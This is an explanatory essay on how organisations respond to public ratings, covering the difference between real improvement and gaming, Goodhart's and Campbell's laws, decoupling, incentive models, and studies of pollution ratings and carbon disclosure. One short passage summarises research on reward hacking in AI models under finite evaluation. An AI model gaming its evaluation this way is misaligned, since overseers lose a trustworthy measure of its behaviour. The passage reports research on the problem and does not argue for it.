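# How companies respond to being publicly rated: improvement versus gaming the metric

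## What a public rating is, and how improvement differs from gaming

A public rating is a score, grade or rank that an outside body publishes for an organisation. Newspapers rank universities, governments publish death rates for hospitals and stars for nursing homes, and non-profit groups now grade AI developers on safety and transparency. A rating that grades several companies on a list of indicators is called a scorecard. Publishers usually want to inform readers, but many also hope to change the organisations they rate. A factory owner who expects the neighbours to read the factory's grade has a reason to pollute less, but also a reason to seek a better grade without polluting less. Scholars have worried about this second kind of response since at least the 1950s.

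### How a rating is built

Take an invented example. A conservation group wants to grade 200 paint factories on how little harm their waste water does to rivers. Low harm is the target quality, the thing the group wants its rating to reflect. Nobody can observe it directly at 200 sites, so the group picks three indicators, observable items that count toward the score: kilograms of a certain solvent discharged per tonne of paint, violations that state inspectors recorded over the past three years, and whether the factory has published a water policy. It marks each item from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and adds them up with weights:

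score = 50 × discharge + 30 × violations + 20 × policy

A factory with 0.4 for discharge, 0.5 for violations and no water policy gets 20 + 15 + 0, or 35 points out of 100. New treatment equipment that raises the discharge mark to 0.8 would add 20 points. Adopting a water policy, which a lawyer can draft in an afternoon, would also add 20. The group probably didn't intend the two to earn the same number of points.

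Raters choose whether to combine everything they measure into one number. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate AI language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue against doing this for AI safety. They would report capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure separately.

The source of the data matters as much as the weights. The solvent figure comes from the factory's own report. Such reports are cheap and detailed, since only the factory knows everything it discharges, but the factory also controls them. The group therefore needs verification, which means checking a company's reported data or claims against evidence the company does not control. The violations come from public records, which inspectors compiled for their own purposes and a factory can't simply change. But the records cover only what inspectors looked for, so a district with few inspectors will have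 many factories that look clean. The group could also run an outside test by taking its own water samples downstream. Managers can't alter the samples, but they can run the plant gently on sampling day if they know the date, and sampling costs far more per site than reading a report. The published policy is harder to classify because anyone can read it, but the company wrote it, and it doesn't show whether staff follow it.

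Once the group publishes the rating, it has an audience of people who read it and can reward or punish the factory: customers, investors, staff, regulators and peers. If the group also publishes its formula, readers can judge how informative the grade is, and factory managers can work out which points take the least effort to earn.

### Improvement, gaming and the other responses

Improvement is a response that raises the target quality, whether or not the score rises. Gaming is a response that raises the score without raising the target quality, or raises it by much more than the change in quality warrants. The warranted score is the one the group would give a factory if it could watch every drain all year. Gaming raises the published score relative to the warranted one, while improvement raises the warranted score and may leave the published one unchanged. For example, a factory that repairs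 a leaking storage tank helps the river, but its published score doesn't rise because no indicator covers tanks.

Both definitions depend on effects, not motive. A manager who installs a filter purely for the points has still improved the factory. So when a factory's rating rises from 35 to 55 points, knowing that the manager wanted the points isn't enough to tell whether the rise came from improvement or gaming.

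Several responses fall between buying a filter and inventing a number, and these involve real work or true statements. *Effort diversion* means moving effort from unmeasured to measured tasks, so that one part of performance improves while another declines. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (2011), in a paper on evaluating social programmes that first appeared in 1976, took an example from studies of Soviet industry. A nail factory made the largest nails it could when its superiors judged it by weight, and the smallest when they judged it by number. The workers did make the nails, but the country went short of the sizes it needed. Whether a diversion amounts to gaming depends on how much the neglected part matters.

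*Selection* means changing which cases enter the measure. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". A surgeon who turns away very sick patients to protect a published death rate does the same.

*Selective disclosure* is publishing true but favourable information and withholding the rest, as when a factory with three outfall pipes describes only the cleanest. *Misreporting* is giving the rater false or inflated data. The two can be hard to tell apart. When some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, officers left citizens' complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the case. The rate could therefore be false even if every recorded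 entry was accurate. Campbell pointed out that outsiders could hardly check, because nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

*Displacement* moves harm to a place, owner or activity that the rating does not cover, as when the paint company sells its dirtiest workshop to a firm outside the 200. *Cosmetic compliance* means adopting the documents, policies or signatures that earn points without changing what the company does.

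A company can also dispute the rating or refuse to take part. It may dispute a figure, the method or the rater's competence. This makes the rating more accurate if it corrects a wrong figure, but less accurate if the rater gives way to avoid a lawsuit. Refusing to take part has some effect when the rater depends on the company's answers to a questionnaire, because the rater must then leave a blank, award a zero or guess, but almost none when the data come from public records. Neither response is improvement, and either is gaming only if it pushes the score above what the company's conduct warrants.

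### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on ratings often treat two "laws" as if they were one. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, drew his from Britain's attempts to control the money supply. His research had found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, so officials expected to control money by moving rates. This was one of the Bank's arguments for the change made in 1971, when the British authorities dropped direct limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

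The relationship for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) put much of the blame on the reform. Banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it back. The relationship for narrow money, which excludes those deposits, held. Goodhart was intrigued that, across developed countries in 1972–74, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

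In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

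According to the entry, officials who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not step in when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. The popular version leaves this out. A rater can end up in the same position, because a group that has spent years promoting its scorecard will be glad to announce that scores are up.

Campbell made two claims about social statistics. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely its use will "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track. The clearance rate illustrates both. Unrecorded complaints made the rate inaccurate, and plea bargaining then corrupted the justice process itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of earlier unsolved burglaries, which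 raised the clearance rate. The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of those burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

Goodhart's law concerns information. A relationship that officials relied on stops holding, so they can no longer infer one thing from the other. The law doesn't claim that the economy, or the river, gets worse, whereas Campbell's second claim is that the activity itself deteriorates. For a public rating, this is the difference between a grade that has become useless and one that does harm. Goodhart also described a collapse once control begins, while Campbell described corruption that grows as more depends on the number. Campbell's comparison of two sets of figures for Chicago fits this gradual pattern. People trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had far more elaborate precautions. Campbell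 thought they were right to, because for decades jobs, money and power had depended on votes and very little had depended on the census.

Both laws were first stated with little evidence. Goodhart had a few years of monetary data, and Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". Campbell also thought that some indicator systems, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Neither law rules out improvement. The solvent figure may become a poorer guide to river health every year after the group starts publishing it, even as the rivers get cleaner.

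### Decoupling

Cosmetic compliance has a longer history in sociology, where it is called decoupling, meaning a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its people do. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations have charts, policies, offices and programmes that supposedly coordinate the work, yet researchers kept finding that the work went on without much regard to them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations have these structures because they bring legitimacy. Society expects a proper hospital or firm to have certain departments and procedures, and organisations that adopt them win support and resources whether or not the procedures help.

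The procedures an organization is expected to follow can get in the way of its work or contradict each other. Enforcing them tightly would only put the inconsistency on record, so managers leave a gap between the official procedures and the actual work. They delegate to professionals without looking too closely, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results, and let inspection become a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan summed up the switch from results to procedures as "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." They expected this most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as in schools, since a graduate's education is much harder to inspect than a car.

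Meyer and Rowan deliberately avoided treating all this as fraud, writing that the confidence such ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent". People inside the organisation mostly assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and many work hard behind the scenes to make sure things turn out well. But Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theory with illustrations, and it does not measure how often practice differs from policy.

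The sociologists Bromley and Powell (2012) later widened the term in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They observed that organisations now face growing pressure to bring practice into line with policy, and they added a different gap, in which staff carry out the policy faithfully but it does little for the goal. This gap is awkward for any rater, because an auditor could confirm that the paint factory holds every meeting its water policy requires even if the meetings have not made the river any cleaner.

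### Three invented cases

Suppose a factory has filtered its waste water for ten years without ever writing the practice down. After a rating is introduced, it publishes a policy describing what it already does, and its score goes from 35 to 55. This isn't improvement, because the river is no cleaner. It isn't gaming either, because the old score was too low for a factory with a good filter and the new one is closer to what the factory deserves. A rise counts as gaming only if it leaves the score higher than the company deserves, so defining gaming as any rise in score without a rise in quality is too broad. If the group were rating openness, publishing the policy would itself be an improvement. The factory has also given up some flexibility. Some organisations seem to avoid writing a formal policy, even for a practice that outsiders can see, because a policy raises expectations and makes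 the practice harder to change or abandon.

A different factory replaces the 100 kilograms of listed solvent it discharges each month with 100 kilograms of a substitute that the group does not measure. Its discharge mark rises from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 30 points. If the new chemical does a tenth of the damage per kilogram, the harm from this source falls by 90 per cent and the points are roughly fair. If it does four-fifths of the damage, the harm falls by only a fifth but the factory still gets full credit, which is gaming by displacement. If it does more damage than the old one, the rating has made the river worse, which is Campbell's second claim. This kind of gaming doesn't require anyone to lie. Every figure the factory reports is true in all three cases, and its chemists may even believe the substitute is safer, particularly if nobody has studied it much.

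To earn the 20 points for a water policy, the directors of a third factory pledge that no untreated water will leave the site, but they don't intend to change anything. At first this is cosmetic compliance, and a researcher who visited a year later would record it that way. In the third year a treatment tank fails, and the plant manager wants to discharge untreated water for a week during repairs. An engineer refuses to sign and quotes the policy. The directors could overrule her, but the policy is on their website with their names under it, and a local reporter has already called. They stop production for the week and pay for a second tank the following spring. The factory's score stays at 55 because it received its points for the policy three years earlier.

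## When improving pays better than gaming

A manager who wants a higher score can compare the cost of earning a point by cleaning up with the cost of earning one on paper. The case for public ratings depends partly on how that comparison comes out. It also depends on whether the score is worth chasing at all and whether it measures the right thing. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

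1. The score tracks the target quality.
2. An audience sees the score and cares about it.
3. The audience's reaction costs or benefits the company.
4. Improving is a cheaper way to raise the score than gaming.

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, described a similar chain for American disclosure laws, which they called the "action cycle". Companies publish information, users notice it and change their choices, and companies notice the changed choices and respond. Fung and colleagues also said that a policy has effects if people or companies visibly change what they do, but is effective only if those changes significantly advance the policy's goal. A rating that leads to a lot of gaming therefore has effects but may not be effective.

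### When a premise fails

If a score doesn't track the quality it is meant to measure, a company that tries to raise its score will work on the wrong thing. Fung and colleagues noted that nutrition labels sometimes led dieters to products low in fat but high in calories. A food company that responded by making more of these products would have met its customers' demand without making anyone healthier.

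American attempts to publicise medical errors ran into several problems. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Fung and colleagues judged the states' disclosure systems ineffective. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome could take a long investigation, so the figures were a doubtful guide to safety. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and went on asking their doctors, relatives and friends. Patients who did read one often couldn't act on it, because their hospital stay was unplanned or their location and insurance left them little choice. A hospital with a bad record therefore had little business to lose, and so little reason to game the figures.

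Companies can also improve just because their managers expect the audience to react. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, cited research finding that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution before the public and the press had responded to the published figures.

When a company cares about its score but gaming is the easier way to raise it, the score rises and quality doesn't keep pace. This is hard to spot because a higher score looks like good news. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County, introduced in the late 1990s, are a much-cited success. Restaurants had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's checklist. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hygiene improved. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie also credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital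 admissions for foodborne illness, but that effect is disputed.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data, added new data on reported illnesses, and concluded that the fall did not hold up. They pointed to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which had hit Southern California. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion, but reported that the decline was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. This could be because the outbreak raised illness across the south and then faded, or because the grades also made restaurants in neighbouring counties more careful. The benefit to health is therefore uncertain, even if diners and restaurants did react.

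### A factory that can both improve and game

A small model makes the word "cheaper" more precise. Suppose the paint factory can raise its score by q points through real improvement and by g points through gaming, so that

score gain = q + g

Each point is worth b to the factory, in thousands of dollars. Improvement costs ½·c_q·q² and gaming costs ½·c_g·g². The squares mean that each further point costs more than the one before, as when a factory fixes its easiest leaks first. The factory picks q and g to make its net benefit as large as possible:

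b(q + g) − ½·c_q·q² − ½·c_g·g²

A little more improvement earns b per point and costs c_q·q per point, so the factory keeps improving until these are equal. The same reasoning applies to gaming, which gives

q = b/c_q and g = b/c_g

Let b = 8, c_q = 4 and c_g = 1. The factory's score rises by 10 points. It spends $32,000 on gaming, which adds 8 points, and $8,000 on real improvement, which adds 2. Gaming has the lower cost here, but the factory still improves a little because, after 8 points of gaming, gaming another point would cost as much as earning one through further repairs.

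Suppose the rater starts auditing, which raises c_g to 12. The table compares this with a case where the rater doesn't audit but the reward for each point doubles.

| | b | c_g | Real improvement | Gaming | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Checks | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| No checks, double reward | 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

With audits, three-quarters of the rise in the score is real instead of a fifth, so the score is much more informative. The river is as clean as it was without them, but the score rises less, so a rater who looked only at the scores might think the audits had spoiled a successful programme. The audits do save the factory about $29,000 of pointless spending on gaming. Doubling the reward, b, doubles both improvement and gaming, so the real share of the rise stays at c_g/(c_q + c_g). A rater who wants cleaner rivers could also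 try to lower c_q, for instance by publishing how other factories cut their discharge. Halving c_q to 2 would double the improvement.

Checks add no improvement in this model because the costs of improving and gaming are separate. In a real factory, the same few people may do both. Suppose time spent manipulating figures makes repairs more expensive, represented by adding ½·q·g to the factory's costs. Then real improvement is about 1.1 points without checks and 1.9 with them. Checks might also make readers trust the score more, which would raise b. Even with separate costs, if b rose from 8 to 12 when checks were introduced, improvement would rise from 2 points to 3.

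The smooth cost curves are another simplification, because a factory often can't buy a fraction of a filter. If the only filter on the market adds 2 points and costs $20,000, a reward of $8,000 per point won't pay for it, and the factory will only game the rating. At $11,000 per point, it will buy the filter. The model also treats every point as equally valuable, whereas a company one point short of a higher grade has far more to gain from another point than a company in the middle of a band.

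### When companies differ in skill at gaming

A reader who knew all these numbers could undo the gaming. If every factory gains 8 points that way, the reader can subtract 8 from each score and get the right answer. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, traced the loss of information to differences between companies. In their model,

observed score = natural score + stakes × gaming ability

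A company's natural score is the one it would get if nothing depended on the score. Gaming ability includes skill, resources and willingness. In the factory model, gaming ability corresponds to 1/c_g and the stakes correspond to b.

Suppose one factory has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 0.25, while another has a natural score of 50 and a gaming ability of 2. Without stakes, they would score 60 and 50, and the ranking would be correct. At stakes of 8, they score 62 and 66, so the dirtier factory ranks higher, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell that the ranking is wrong.

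Campbell's claim that corruption grows as more depends on an indicator can be expressed mathematically. If companies' natural scores and gaming abilities are equally spread out and unrelated, the published scores account for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variation in natural scores, where s is the stakes. The share is 100 per cent when s is 0, half when s is 1, and a fifth when s is 2. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that adding observers can have a similar effect, making the same data less informative for those who already used it. For example, investors who have relied on a rating for years may find it less useful once a government starts awarding contracts by it.

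How much gaming distorts a rating depends largely on which companies are good at it. Frankel and Kartik thought that online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, so the worst sellers get the largest boost. They expected the reverse with school tests, since pupils from better-off families tend to have both better schooling and more coaching. Coaching then exaggerates the differences between pupils but distorts their ranking less.

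Frankel and Kartik concluded that decision-makers should respond to gameable data less strongly than the data seem to warrant. But they assumed that everything companies do to raise their scores is gaming, not improvement. They also considered only rules in which the reward rises linearly with the score, and noted that their advice could reverse if the decision-maker wants both to judge accurately and to encourage effort. Most raters want both. *Scoring Strategic Agents*, a related paper, allows several indicators and finds that people distort each one in proportion to their ability to distort it.

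### When the rating covers only part of the work

So far the factory's conduct has been treated as a single quantity. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It starts from a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

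A simplified version shows how this effort diversion works. The paint factory has ten days of engineering time a month. It spends e1 days on cutting solvent discharge, which counts toward the rating, and e2 days on maintaining storage tanks, which doesn't. It chooses the split that maximises

ln e1 + ln e2 + b·e1

The two logarithms stand for whatever reasons the factory had to do both jobs before anyone rated it, such as professional pride or fear of an accident. They grow more and more slowly, so the tenth day on a job is worth less than the first. The last term is the reward from the rating. At the best split, one more day is worth the same on either job:

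1/e1 + b = 1/e2

Without a rating, b is 0 and the factory spends 5 days each on discharge and tanks. With b = 0.3, it spends about 7.7 days on discharge and 2.3 on tanks. Nobody has lied, and the solvent figure really has improved, but the tanks get less than half as much time as before.

Whether this does harm depends on how good the original split was. If both jobs matter equally to the river, 5 and 5 was ideal and any reward makes things worse. Suppose discharge matters three times as much, so that the benefit to the river is 3·ln e1 + ln e2. The ideal split is then 7.5 and 2.5, and a reward of about 0.27 produces it exactly. Raising the reward helps up to that point, but each further increase does harm. At b = 2, when the split is roughly 9.5 and 0.5, the river is worse off than it was with no rating. Raters who find that a modest reward did some good therefore can't assume that a larger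 one will do more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general rule for the employer. Leaving aside an adjustment for measurement error, the best reward for the measured task is

B1 − B2 × (C12/C22)

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. If B1 is 3, B2 is 2 and half a unit is lost, the best reward is 3 − (2 × 0.5) = 2. If two units are lost, the formula gives −1, so the employer should offer no reward for the measured task, even though it is worth doing and easy to measure. The fraction is negative when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who goes out to adjust the filters may notice a leaking tank on the way. If each unit of measured effort adds half a unit of unmeasured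 effort, the best reward rises to 4.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case is a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The two economists proved that a fixed fee is best in this case, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention to finishing on time. They suggested that this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial building contracts often do because commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

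The result for the contractor assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus and that an hour on either task is equally tiring. The factory example makes the stronger assumption that the total is fixed at ten days. A company that can hire more engineers might not neglect anything. If extra days cost 0.2 each, in the same units as the benefits, a reward of 0.1 leads the factory to spend 10 days on discharge and still 5 on tanks. With only ten days available, the same reward would lead it to spend 6.2 on discharge and 3.8 on tanks. Effort diversion is therefore most likely where the scarce input is something money can't quickly buy, such as the attention of a few senior people. A rater also has less control than an employer, because it chooses the formula but the audience decides how much a point is worth.

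In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) applied the theory to AI models in training. They proved that, under their assumptions, a model will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation leaves out. They assume, among other things, that apart from the evaluation, the model already weighs every quality as its designer would. A company that had been neglecting the rated task doesn't meet this assumption. In the example where discharge matters three times as much, the factory spent too long on its tanks before it was rated.

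### When a formula can draw out real effort

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator can choose a scoring rule that makes people do the useful work. In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each. Cheating raises either mark by more, since an hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour spent looking up homework answers adds 3 to the homework alone.

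The teacher can still get the student to study. If marks rise in proportion to effort, and the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w, an hour of studying adds 2w + 2(1 − w), or 2, to the final grade. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3w, and an hour of copying homework adds 3(1 − w). Studying is best whenever w is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 90 per cent, cheating on it adds 2.7, which is more than studying adds, so the student cheats.

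Studying is the best choice when the weights are balanced because it raises both marks. The same can be true for the paint factory. Better treatment equipment lowers the solvent figure and prevents violations, while under-reporting solvent helps only with the first and running the plant gently on inspection days helps only with the second. Better equipment doesn't earn the points for a published water policy, so the factory will pay a lawyer to write one whatever else it does.

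Balancing the weights stops working when cheating is easy enough. If cheating added 5 marks an hour instead of 3, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating on each piece of work. Both marks would be the same, and the student would have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No weights can then make studying worthwhile. A more elaborate formula can't either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that any other rule rewarding higher marks can. When every weighting fails, the rater has to find different indicators or make cheating harder.

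Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed a fixed budget of effort and a rational student who cares only about the grade and understands the grading rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the result. Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator must also know how many marks each kind of effort earns, including each kind of cheating. A teacher may roughly know this, but a conservation group grading 200 factories would have to get the information from the factories.

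## Pollution ratings and emissions disclosure as evidence of real improvement

Researchers need a measure of corporate conduct that is independent of a rating to find out whether the rating improved that conduct. No such measure exists for most kinds of conduct. Pollution is an exception, at least in the United States, where a 1986 law requires plants in certain industries to report how many pounds of about 650 toxic chemicals they release each year. These figures are published in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The plants' self-reports contain errors, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects sites and can fine those that break the reporting rules.

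### KLD widens its coverage

KLD Research & Analytics was an American agency that rated companies for investors who cared about social and environmental conduct. Its analysts gave companies environmental "strengths" for things like recycling or clean energy and "concerns" for things like hazardous waste or trouble with regulators. KLD extended its ratings to an index of the 1,000 largest listed US companies in 2001 and to the next 2,000 in 2003. The companies hadn't asked to be rated, and KLD chose them by size, not by how much they polluted. Researchers could therefore treat the expansion as a natural experiment, an event that sorts companies into groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

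Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, tracked the toxic emissions of nearly 600 US companies. Companies that KLD had newly rated as poor went on to cut their emissions more than companies it had newly rated more favourably and companies it had never rated. The cuts came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply.

Both conditions fit the factory model, in which a company improves more when a point is worth more to it or costs less to earn. In an earlier draft, *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel argued that poor performers tend to have the cheapest improvements available, because they can copy cleaner companies' practices or buy off-the-shelf equipment. A company that has already made the easy improvements needs expensive new technology to go further. Regulation makes improvement more valuable, since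 a company with a bad environmental reputation can expect officials to watch it more closely.

Cheap improvements can be mundane. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples from the register's reports. An electronics company cut its lead emissions by changing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. A chemical wholesaler fitted its filling equipment with automatic shut-offs and drip cups. Another chemicals firm sent shift supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks. Managers can make such changes within months of a bad rating, soon enough for the effects to appear in these studies, which cover only a few years.

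### Would the worst polluters have improved anyway?

Companies with bad records tend to improve whether or not anyone rates them, so improvement after a poor rating doesn't by itself show that the rating worked. Part of this improvement is chance. Suppose that every factory discharges 100 kilograms of solvent a month on average, but that in any given year luck puts half of them at 120 and half at 80. If a rater marks the factories at 120 as poor, their average will fall by a sixth to 100 the following year, even if they change nothing. Dirty plants may also catch up because cleaner equipment gets cheaper, or because inspectors target the worst sites first.

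Comparing rated companies with unrated ones accounts for anything that affected all companies, such as a recession. It accounts for the catching-up problem only if the researchers also adjust for how dirty each company was to begin with. Chatterji and Toffel did so with an indicator for companies whose emissions were high relative to their size, and Sharkey and Bromley copied it. This adjustment is crude because it only separates companies above their industry's median from those below.

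Sharkey and Bromley studied the same expansion of KLD's ratings, comparing each of 252 companies with itself in earlier years over the period from 2000 to 2004. Poorly rated companies cut emissions relative to unrated ones, as Chatterji and Toffel had found, but so did companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings, and the two groups' cuts did not differ significantly. Companies without a bad record had much less to recover from, so chance and catching up can't easily explain their cuts. The result also complicates Chatterji and Toffel's explanation, because it suggests that companies may respond to being rated at all and not specifically to the shame of a poor rating.

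The direction of these estimates is more believable than their size. Taken literally, they imply that a poor rating cut a company's emissions by about 83 per cent and a better one by about 92 per cent, which is more than anyone could expect from measures such as drip cups and leak patrols. Sharkey and Bromley measured emissions as the logarithm of pounds plus one. On that scale, a drop from 10,000 pounds to zero counts about thirteen times as much as a drop from a million pounds to half a million, though the second removes fifty times as much pollution. A few small emitters that got close to zero could therefore account for much of the average effect.

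### Rated competitors and unrated bystanders

Sharkey and Bromley mainly studied what happens to a company when KLD rates its competitors. They identified competitors by how similarly companies described their products in their annual filings, then calculated the share of each company's competitors that KLD had rated. Ratings of competitors could affect a company because customers and investors who want to avoid a poorly rated company have more alternatives, managers can see whom to copy, and an unrated company may expect to be rated soon.

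Across the sample, each extra percentage point of rated competitors went with emissions about 6.6 per cent lower, a figure that deserves the same suspicion as the others. The pattern across types of company is more informative:

| KLD's rating of the company | Did emissions fall as KLD rated more competitors? |
|---|---|
| Good, mixed or neutral | Yes, in every setting |
| Poor | Only in highly regulated or highly competitive industries |
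| None | Only in highly regulated industries |

The bottom row shows that a rating can change companies it doesn't cover, but only where regulators already put pressure on them. The middle row may matter more to a rater, since poor performers are usually the companies it most wants to change. Poorly rated companies did not respond to their competitors' ratings when neither regulators nor competitors put pressure on them. In competitive industries, those with an average share of rated competitors appeared to raise their emissions relative to unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley suggested that some of them had decided to compete on price and product and give up on environmental performance. They concluded that ratings work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

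KLD did not randomly choose which companies to rate, so something else might have reduced emissions across whole industries just as KLD was rating more of their members. Sharkey and Bromley controlled for falling emissions among a company's competitors, and the result held. They also controlled for the number of plants each company reported, since selling a dirty plant lowers a company's total emissions without making the air cleaner.

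The remaining possibility is that companies misreported their emissions. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that companies would be less willing to falsify figures where inspectors visit often, so fictitious cuts should be smaller in those states. The reported cuts were no smaller there. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the test used the state where a company had its headquarters, though its plants may be elsewhere, and applied inspection rates from 2009 to emissions from 2000–2004.

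Sharkey and Bromley also argued that if gaming were widespread, ratings would have improved while emissions stayed flat. Instead, emissions among rated companies fell steeply between 2001 and 2004, while the share with good ratings dropped from 11.5 to 4.7 per cent. But KLD added many smaller companies between those years, so the figures for 2001 and 2004 cover different sets of companies.

### Companies that backed away from a good rating

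All of this assumes that companies want a good rating. KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s, included one for philanthropy. A company that gave at least 1.5 per cent of its pretax profits to charity counted as generous. Steven Lydenberg, one of KLD's founders, hoped companies below that threshold would give more to earn the label.

Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University found the reverse in a 2022 study, summarised in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). Companies that KLD rated as generous cut their charitable giving by about a quarter, from above 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5 per cent. Companies below the threshold for that rating did not react.

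Lewis and Carlos think that the label embarrassed managers. Most people in business at the time believed that a company should maximise its value to shareholders, so investors would take a public award for generosity as a sign that the company was giving their money away. The award also brought more scrutiny. Analysts and institutional investors eventually marked down favourably rated companies, but more slowly than the companies cut their giving, which suggests that managers anticipated the reaction. Analysts and investors cared about the score and could punish a company for it, as the case for ratings requires, but they wanted the score to be lower.

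The catching-up objection applies here in reverse, because unusually generous companies might drift back to the average even without a rating. Lewis and Carlos answered that the gap in giving between the two groups had lasted for many years before the rating existed. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that some of the generous companies learned they were giving more than they needed to for a good name, since they ended up, on average, almost exactly at KLD's threshold. Either way, the target quality fell. The finding concerns charity in a particular decade and doesn't imply that a good pollution rating makes companies pollute more, and Sharkey and Bromley's better-rated companies polluted less.

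### Publishing the figure without a grade

Governments have also required companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions without rating the figures. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied a 2013 British rule that required UK-incorporated listed companies to disclose these emissions in their annual reports, including direct emissions from their own sites and indirect emissions from the energy they bought.

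Most of this information was already public. Industrial sites in the European Union's emissions trading scheme reported their direct emissions to a public register, but a reader who wanted a company's total had to find all its sites and add them up. The rule required companies to report a single total where shareholders would see it.

Downar and colleagues themselves added up the emissions of 127 listed companies. About two dozen were UK companies covered by the rule, and the rest were in other European countries. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the study compared how emissions changed in the two groups between 2009 and 2018 and attributed the UK companies' additional reduction to the rule. That reduction was about 8 per cent, and between 7 and 9 per cent in different versions of the analysis. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 per cent, so the companies were not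 just producing less. Gross margins did not change significantly.

This is unusually good evidence against misreporting because outside verifiers checked the site figures in the same way before and after the rule. Companies already had a reason to under-report, since they had to hold an allowance for each tonne they emitted, and the annual report only added to that reason.

Displacement is harder to rule out. Downar and colleagues measured only direct emissions, and they noted that a company can shut its own power plant and buy electricity instead, which moves the emissions to the supplier. They also had no data on sites outside Europe. And because the trading scheme capped total emissions, a company that burned less fuel could sell its spare allowances to another that burned more. The effect on the climate may therefore have been smaller than the 8 per cent suggests. The sample of UK companies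 was also small, and the same rule introduced other environmental reporting that could have influenced the result.

Downar and colleagues called the mechanism a "pillory", meaning that customers, staff and investors dislike emissions, and managers expect to have to justify high reported emissions. They inferred this from the cuts and did not observe anyone applying pressure. They found that companies with many sites, sectors and foreign operations cut less, perhaps because head office has more trouble getting local managers to act. They also cited a similar result from American mining, where safety improved after a law made companies repeat already public mine-safety records in their annual reports.

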